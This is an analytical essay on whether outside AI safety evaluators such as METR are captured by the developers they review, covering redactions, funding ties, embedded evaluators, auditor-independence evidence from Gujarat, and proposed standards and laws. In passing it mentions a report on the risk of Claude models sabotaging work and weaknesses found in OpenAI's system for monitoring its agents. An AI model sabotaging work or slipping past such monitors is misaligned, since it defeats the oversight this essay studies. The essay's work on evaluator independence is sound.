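Regulators and reviewers can adopt an industry's outlook through status, contact and shared identity, even if the industry doesn't pay them as clients pay auditors. This is called cultural capture. The law professor James Kwak developed the idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) to help explain why American regulators were so lenient with banks before 2008. In a passage quoted by ProMarket, he argued that the industry had won regulators over partly by "convincing them that financial deregulation was in the public interest".

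According to Kwak, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. A mission narrative could influence safety reviewers in all three ways. It lets reviewers see themselves as part of a group with a great purpose, it comes from famous and successful people, and reviewers may hear it from friends.

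The theory of cultural capture is hard to test. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". A regulator who already believed in free markets would have made many of the same decisions without meeting a banker. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on social ties are scarce. Separating influence from prior agreement would take a record of what regulators believed beforehand, as it would for the senators who called AI inevitable. Capture should also be strongest towards the companies a regulator knows best.

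Kevin Wei and colleagues looked for capture in American AI policy in 2024 by interviewing 17 experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider, and seven named cultural capture through status. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They gave informed opinions at a time when the United States had little AI regulation, and the study did not measure whether any official's judgment had changed.

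Some states have since passed laws on independent review, and the reviewers working under them could also be captured. Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits of catastrophic risk. California has created an official status for verification organizations but does not make developers use them. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators embedded in companies will come to see evaluation as a service to developers. They also want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks need regulation, partly to limit the influence of evaluators' own ideologies. They argue from how institutions are likely to behave and present no measurements of captured evaluators.

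### Whether a belief is a conflict of interest

In a 2016 article on medical research, *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued against treating a shared outlook like a financial tie, even if it can bias a reviewer. They reasoned that because every researcher has beliefs, counting beliefs as conflicts would make financial ties look like one ordinary interest among many. It could also exclude people because of the experience and commitments that make them well informed.

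Others reply that loyalty to a theory or a group also biases findings, and that ignoring it leaves a real danger unmanaged. Moore and colleagues' experiments support them on one point, since agents on a fixed fee still favoured their clients. It can be just as hard to judge fairly when a friend is involved. In 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a Supreme Court case involving his friend Dick Cheney, the vice president, with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. Scalia scoffed at the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap". His response assumes that influence requires payment, but having a client was enough to bias the agents in the experiments.

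But these experiments tested the effect of working for a side, which is narrower than holding a belief. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, the side that had supposedly hired the experts affected their scores, but differences in scores had no detectable link to the experts' attitudes towards sex offenders, according to Pacific Standard. This is one result from one field, but it fits Bero and Grundy's view that having convictions is different from having a conflict of interest.

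By Bero and Grundy's argument, a reviewer should not be excluded for believing, as some developers do, that AI could end civilization. The belief is relevant to H, the size of the possible harm, and colleagues can debate it openly, which they cannot do with a shareholding. Excluding everyone who holds it would remove many of the people who have studied the danger longest. Their replacements would not be neutral either, since a reviewer who regards talk of extinction as marketing may dismiss a real warning sign in the test results. Listing fear of extinction beside shares in the developer on a disclosure form would also make the shares seem less remarkable.

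The opposing argument becomes stronger if the reviewer believes that civilization's survival depends on one particular developer staying ahead. Evidence that this developer's model is dangerous is then bad news for the reviewer as well as the company. Even if unpaid, the reviewer is in a position similar to that of an expert working for a client, and may recheck alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones.

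Even so, the experiments don't show which way such a reviewer would lean. A seller's agent only wants a high price, but this reviewer also wants the developer's models to be safe and could be stricter as a result. Fear of extinction alone is therefore a poor reason to exclude a reviewer, but loyalty to the developer deserves the same scrutiny as a close friendship with its staff. People who mean to be fair tend to expect bias in others but not in themselves, so asking reviewers about their loyalty will catch only some cases.

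## What is known about AI evaluators and the developers they review

Much of what the public knows about relations between AI evaluators and developers comes from METR, which publishes notes on its funding, its agreements with companies and the compromises it has made. This openness makes METR the easiest evaluator to criticize, but evaluators that disclose less may have the same or worse problems.

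### The compromises METR has disclosed

In its May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgment calls. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR would mention this only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and the report omits some interesting supporting detail without telling readers.

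In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions. It called the exercise an excellent step forward, but said it was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

Letting companies withdraw without public notice could distort the picture more than any single omission. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw when they expect unfavorable findings. Readers then see serious problems at one company in eight, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%. METR named four participants, and outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew.

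Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but it becomes a bias if equally weak claims favorable to the company stay in. METR disclosed only how it handled unfavorable claims, so readers cannot tell whether it held favorable ones to the same standard.

Avoiding comparisons between developers makes their mission narratives harder to test, because developers justify going ahead partly by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. METR had inside information from four developers at once, which put it in an unusually good position to check that claim. But if it had published a ranking, the company that came last might have stopped cooperating.

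METR could disclose only the compromises it had noticed, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments noticed only part of their own bias.

### Control over the text

Developers have had varying degrees of control over what METR publishes about them. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the process was still a pilot and that the two organizations had a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic let METR publish the review without redactions. METR wanted later agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. None of the four companies in the May report had a right to block it.

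In September, METR (2026) summarized its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. A company's right to edit or veto a report can affect the report even if the company never uses that right, because an evaluator who wants the report published has to consider what the company will accept.

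The Mythos summary also shows how much an evaluator may depend on a developer for facts. METR relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, half the time considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice.

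### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could reduce this dependence by examining a developer's systems and records directly. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators who would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and training processes are aligned with human intentions. OpenAI made a similar promise that month.

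Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, with nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The article also reports that Anthropic supplied company hardware and workspace, and that it cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

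This arrangement gives evaluators more evidence that could contradict the developer. It also puts them in daily contact with people who believe in the developer's mission. Kwak thought bank regulators had absorbed the banks' outlook through this kind of contact.

By the time of the announcement, METR staff had been working at Anthropic for two months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took roughly 28 person-weeks, whereas evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell model use.

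METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

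A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

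The commercial reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But the redactions remove a safeguard that a member of METR's staff considers important. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too and companies find it harder to get away with using "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this ideal when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, though METR withheld its prompts and code.

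The November assessment was much further from that ideal. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where it mattered most, and METR's critics doubt that judgment is independent.

### Money, friends and careers

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the British AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months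 to August 2026.

Critics say that AI evaluators and developers belong to the same small network of funders, staff and friends. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Others object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

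METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing is a good answer for that investigation, but it doesn't settle what should happen when METR next examines OpenAI. The FDA would treat a comparable relationship as an appearance issue and decide before the meeting whether the member could take part. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. The FDA had much the same difficulty when it looked for experts without conflicts.

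*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) covers both METR and the wider AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that has published conditions for embedded evaluation. It maps the links between these organizations, AI companies and charities. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suggests applying this test to an imaginary group of environmental inspectors with similar ties to BP and Shell.

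The map shows that ties are common, but it doesn't measure their effect. Ties were also common on drug panels, yet the bias among members tied only to the sponsor appeared modest. A map of any small technical field would probably show many ties too. This objection doesn't undermine Bak-Coleman's main argument, which is about legitimacy. If the public would not trust inspectors with these ties, the inspectors' reports will not reassure people even when they are right.

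In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally have to withdraw.

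Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety work. Its main backers are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Under an earlier name, it funded the organization that METR split off from. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut this tie but notes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the research organization RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR but admits having no proof.

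The essay's case about tokens is stronger. METR uses large amounts of free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and Gyges estimates that they would sell for many millions of dollars. This arrangement may breach Anthropic's own rule that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised $71 million in six months, however, so it could probably buy many tokens if a developer stopped providing them for free. It could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records, which only the developer can grant.

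Two of Gyges's other objections would apply even if an evaluator had no friends at Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR can examine only a small part of what the company does. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, so Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors fails on this point.

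### Reviews that contradicted the developer

METR has embarrassed Anthropic several times, which would be unlikely if it had become a friendly extension of the company. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

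METR, an outside reviewer, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the company's public wording, "less than two". Anthropic's wording was defensible, because 1.97 is below two, but it left out the company's own doubt. METR noticed the omission and told the public about it. Senator Blumenthal left out a similar caveat when he listed curing cancer among AI's uses.

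In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The review of the February report led to expected changes in the text. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five at first chose an answer other than the least worrying one. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. Checking only the unwelcome answers can bias a result even when each check is reasonable. METR objected to the selective follow-up but rated it a minor issue, because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed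 anyone hard.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer, so it removed that criticism from an updated version of its review. METR published both versions and recommended the original to readers. Publishing both was a good decision because, with only the updated version, outsiders could not have seen what METR first objected to.

An earlier review shows why keeping both versions is useful. While METR was reviewing a 2025 report on the risk that Claude models might sabotage people's work, its list of issues fell from 23 to 12, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR says the published report addressed many of its objections, which probably explains most of the fall, but the count alone can't show whether METR also talked itself out of some of them.

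METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by early November 2026. In three of them, it criticized Anthropic's reasoning or wording but still agreed that the risk was low. This is only weak evidence that METR is lenient, because a strict reviewer would also have agreed if the risk really was low. Suppose a strict reviewer accepts a claim of this kind 90% of the time and a lenient one always accepts it. Three acceptances would then be only about 1.4 times (1/0.9³) as likely from a lenient reviewer as from a strict one.

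The criticisms were also less damaging to Anthropic than they might have been, because Claude Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months when the February review was published in May. These reviews show that METR will tell a company that its evidence is inadequate, but not whether it would tell a company that a finished, profitable model was too dangerous to release.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

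Evaluators depend on a developer's staff as well as its management, because employees explain the data and know what to ask for. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

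The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

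The public record does not show who is right. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff tell an outside organization, and an employee can break them while trying to help a safety review. Whichever account is correct, other employees may become more guarded with evaluators, especially if they cannot tell what they are allowed to share. The evaluator would then receive less information even though its formal access had not changed.

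Despite the dispute, METR published an account on October 22 of several weaknesses that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. This doesn't rule out a chilling effect, because the testing presumably took place before the dismissals, and a loss of candour among staff would show up in later reviews, if at all.

### Too lenient or too alarmed

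Critics of evaluators' shared outlook disagree about how it biases their judgment. Gyges and Bak-Coleman worry that evaluators will be lenient with companies where many of their friends and former colleagues work. Others suspect evaluators of exaggerating danger.

The second charge has a plausible mechanism. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening findings about a model's capabilities attract the media, and that a 1% rate of bad behaviour makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate. Developers may welcome such findings too, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Leicht adds that some funders support both evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Evaluators would gain work and income if those groups succeeded.

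METR also has its own mission. It says it publishes evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes" and warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. People who joined an organization to give early warnings may be quick to conclude that a warning is needed.

METR has not been consistently alarmist. It agreed that the risk was low in the three reviews described above, and it more than halved its first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon after checking the results. Its November assessment suggested that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, but it also published figures that weakened this finding. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic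 tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The best evidence that METR was not being alarmist is what its staff believed beforehand. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An evaluator looking for alarming news would be unlikely to start with such a low forecast. One person's forecast does not show what everyone on the assessment believed, but there is even less evidence of the prior beliefs of the senators who called AI inevitable or of most of the drug panels.

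An evaluator can also be both alarmist and lenient, because these concern different judgments. It can overestimate AI's capabilities, which raises its estimate of H, the size of the possible harm, and still underestimate p, the probability that this developer's release will cause that harm. Both errors are to be expected from an evaluator that fully accepts a safety-focused developer's story that the technology is enormously powerful and the company is unusually careful.

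METR's November publications roughly match that description. METR found that AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research and that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. A reviewer who had no interest in the story and read the evidence correctly would have reached the same two findings.

### Dependence on access and belief in the story

An evaluator may soften a report because it needs the developer's cooperation, or because it has come to share the developer's worldview. In the first case, its private opinion is harsher than its report, and a guaranteed right of access should remove the difference. In the second, its private opinion has softened too, so guaranteed access would not help.

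METR's disclosures are direct evidence that it depends on access. It said that its need for good relations had affected the silent exit and its approach to redactions. In the same disclosures, it said it had dropped some unflattering claims. It did not say that any developer's mission narrative had influenced it, but an evaluator influenced in this way might not know. The table compares METR's main actions with those expected under each kind of influence.

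| What METR did | Need for access | Belief in the developer's story | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out some unflattering claims and avoided comparisons | Expected | Possible | Possible for weak claims, less so for comparisons |
| Told the public that Anthropic's survey was weak evidence | Unexpected | Possible | Expected |
| Said that Anthropic had understated its acceleration | Unexpected | Expected, since rapid progress is part of the story | Expected if the evidence supports it |
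| Agreed in three reviews that the risk was low | Expected | Expected | Expected if the risk was low |

The second and third rows are evidence that the need for access does not control everything METR publishes. No row is clearly inconsistent with METR believing the mission narrative, but this does not show that METR has been persuaded, because such a belief would be compatible with any outcome. The record is not enough to isolate the effect of a mission narrative on METR's judgment, and much less is public about other evaluators.

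The finding in the third row embarrassed Anthropic and contradicted its public wording, but this does not by itself prove METR's independence. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that AI is speeding up its own development and that the industry must slow down. White uses it this way in a letter to the House of Commons, moving from METR's "serious" findings to Amodei's call to pace the frontier.

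Two things could explain the change from Greenblatt's low forecast to METR's estimate of two. During those eleven weeks, METR's team saw internal data that no other outsiders had seen. They also spent that time among people who were convinced that progress was accelerating, and interviewed about 15 of them. The data are the more likely cause, because the benchmark results support the same conclusion and the team included people trained to distrust impressions. Finding out how much the company's outlook contributed would require showing the same unredacted data to experts who had never worked at Anthropic, but the company has declined to share the data even with a committee of Parliament.

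## Who should choose, pay and protect reviewers

AI developers can usually choose their outside evaluators, limit what they see and stop working with them. Factories, banks and listed companies have had similar power over their auditors, and reformers have tried to take some of it away. The best evidence on whether reducing that power helps comes from a randomized experiment with pollution auditors in India.

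### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must send the regulator a yearly audit. From 1996, the factories hired and paid the auditors themselves. Auditors could in theory lose their licences for filing false reports, but the regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it gave them only a cursory look.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers designed with the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new system and the rest kept the old one.

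To find out how much the factories polluted, the researchers sent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of their readings for airborne particles as just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and only 7% as above it. The colleges found 19% just below the limit and 59% above. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Many auditors probably never took the measurements, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly.

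The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

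False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

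About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also made the average effect larger; it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

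Nobody can say which change made the audits more accurate, because every factory in the new system got all the changes together. Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently faced a recheck became more accurate at factories under the old system too.

The changes may also have depended on one another. Let B be what an auditor gains by pleasing the factory, q the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Cheating pays if

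B > q × L

Under the old system q was close to zero, so even a small B was enough to make cheating pay. Suppose B is next year's fee of 24,000 rupees and rechecks raise q to 20%. Cheating then pays only if L is below 120,000 rupees. An audit team could take on 15 factories a year, worth 360,000 rupees at the old price, so the threat of losing its licence would deter it. Random assignment reduces B by removing the hope of repeat business, though a factory can still offer a bribe. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, auditors would still have a reason to skip the work.

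This is strong evidence that reviewers report more accurately when the organization under review cannot choose or pay them and someone checks their work. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who share a developer's outlook. Gujarat's auditors often invented readings and presumably knew it, so they could start telling the truth as soon as it was in their interest. A second team could also repeat a reading within days. Another evaluator can often rerun a test of an AI model, but there is no comparable way to recheck a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely.

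The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator with real power, which had cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. AI evaluators rarely report to anyone with comparable power over a developer.

### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, has written a standard for its own field, AEF-1. It dates from December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the evaluator that founded and chairs the forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard's main requirements. Evaluators need enough access, computing power and time for thorough tests. They must control the scope, methods and presentation of their work, and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances.

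*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies similar rules to evaluators inside companies. A frontier developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control.

These rules stop a developer from openly buying a verdict, but they allow an ordinary fee. Even with a flat fee, a reviewer's future income can depend on the findings if a displeased client hires someone else next time. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason to be lenient.

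Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists five gaps in AEF-1, one of which concerns jobs. The checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, but none on recent employment, past consulting or job offers. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still answer "No" to that question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure of the talks, which the checklist did not require. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

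AEF-1 forbids the developer under review from controlling an assessor, but it does not expressly forbid control by the developer's competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has a stake, Goodfire must disclose it but can continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman prefers a rule used by two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competitor can join the discussion but not vote. On drug panels, members with ties to competitors were not noticeably harsher on the sponsor, so a tie to Anthropic would not necessarily make an assessor harsher on OpenAI.

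Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the hope of future access can influence a current evaluation. Better disclosure would help with the first two problems but would do little about the third, because evaluators who disclose that they hope for future access can still be influenced by that hope.

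The criticism is slightly too harsh, because AEF-1's general clause on conflicts would cover a job offer if the evaluator thought it relevant. But experts tend to see bias in others and not in themselves, so a specific question is safer than relying on evaluators to judge what is relevant.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also make auditors disclose financial relationships and require a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. The waiting period would cover the recent jobs that AEF-1's checklist misses and make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly auditor with a job.

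They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. In the Gujarat calculation, such a body would raise both q and L. On payment, they say only that alternatives to having developers pay their auditors need urgent study. Several of the contributors work for organizations that already evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the new body would supervise some of the people proposing it.

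The plan most like the Gujarat reform comes from Kalkar and colleagues. They compare AI evaluation today with credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities could try another agency. Under their plan, the law would make AI companies pay in advance into a common fund. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Each evaluator's bid would set out the tests and evidence it needs, and the administrator would compare prices only among adequate bids. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not choose the one most likely to approve its product.

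Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable verdict or for finding more faults. Not paying per fault is a sensible precaution against alarmism. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. These tests are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks, though Kalkar and colleagues do not suggest paying evaluators according to the results.

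The fund would keep an evaluator's verdict from affecting what any one company pays it, but companies could still bargain as a group over the terms. Kalkar and colleagues cite the FDA's user fees as a model. Those fees came with review deadlines, which may have made some drug reviews worse. AI companies that pay for evaluation might ask for deadlines too.

The administrator would also become very powerful, and could favour evaluators with a particular view of AI. The proposed safeguard is a selection committee whose members serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from cases where they have a conflict. Setting this up would take years, since most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet.

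A voluntary fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum supplying the first share. But the forum is the developers' industry body, and a company that disliked the results could stop paying. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) instead proposes an independent organization to handle accreditation and funding.

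### Protecting access and the report

An evaluator with secure funding still needs access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for a developer and an embedded evaluator to agree on before work begins. The evaluator would have the same access as the developer's own risk assessment staff or senior alignment researchers, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request for more. These terms would make it harder for a developer to restrict access once the findings become unwelcome. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer could not pass by withholding data.

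Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months and have the final say over its text. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The developer could also promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed limits, since fear of a lawsuit can lead evaluators to soften a report as much as a fee can.

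To limit the influence of friendships and career prospects, evaluators could rotate between reviews and wait for a set period before joining a company they had assessed or one of its rivals. Similar rules exist for American nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and auditors. Rotation would make evaluators less likely to absorb a company's outlook through long contact, which is how cultural capture is thought to happen.

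But Charnock and colleagues also want embedded assessments to run continuously, because developers' systems change so fast and each new evaluator would have to learn them from the beginning. As a partial remedy, they suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could periodically review the findings. This seems a good compromise, because people who had not spent months among the developer's staff could then question the conclusions.

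The developer still has to agree to these terms. A contract can protect an evaluator during one review, but the developer can decline to sign one for the next review.

### Evaluators that charge and evaluators that don't

METR refuses payment from AI companies, while Apollo Research charges developers a market fee. Refusing payment removes an obvious reason to please the companies. It also keeps METR from competing on price, as Gujarat's auditors did until nobody was paying for proper measurements.

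Fees are less dangerous if they cover the full cost of the work and come from many clients. An evaluator with five equal clients risks a fifth of its income by offending one of them, rather than all of it. On drug panels, too, members with ties to several companies showed no clear bias towards the sponsor. But there are only a few frontier developers, and all of them would notice if an evaluator became known for harsh reports.

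An evaluator that refuses fees usually depends on donors, and Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as "unpredictable and insufficient" for a large evaluation industry. Donors also have their own opinions about AI, and those who fear a catastrophe will naturally support evaluators who take that fear seriously. Donor funding could therefore reduce the influence of developers' money while increasing the share of evaluators who already accept part of the mission narrative. A commercial firm might have no view about the future of civilization, but it would have a stronger reason to keep its clients happy.

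Neither kind of evaluator controls its own access. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access they needed, were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers count the ability to run and continue tests as part of independence. Still, METR and Apollo have the same problem, because both need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. For AI, control over access may matter more than the fee.

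### What the laws require

American states have begun to legislate on outside review, but they mostly still let developers choose the reviewer. The table shows the position in October 2026 as Kalkar and colleagues describe it.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers use a reviewer? | Rules for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | To gain official status, they must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
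| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | They must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | The state can approve up to five for a pilot program |
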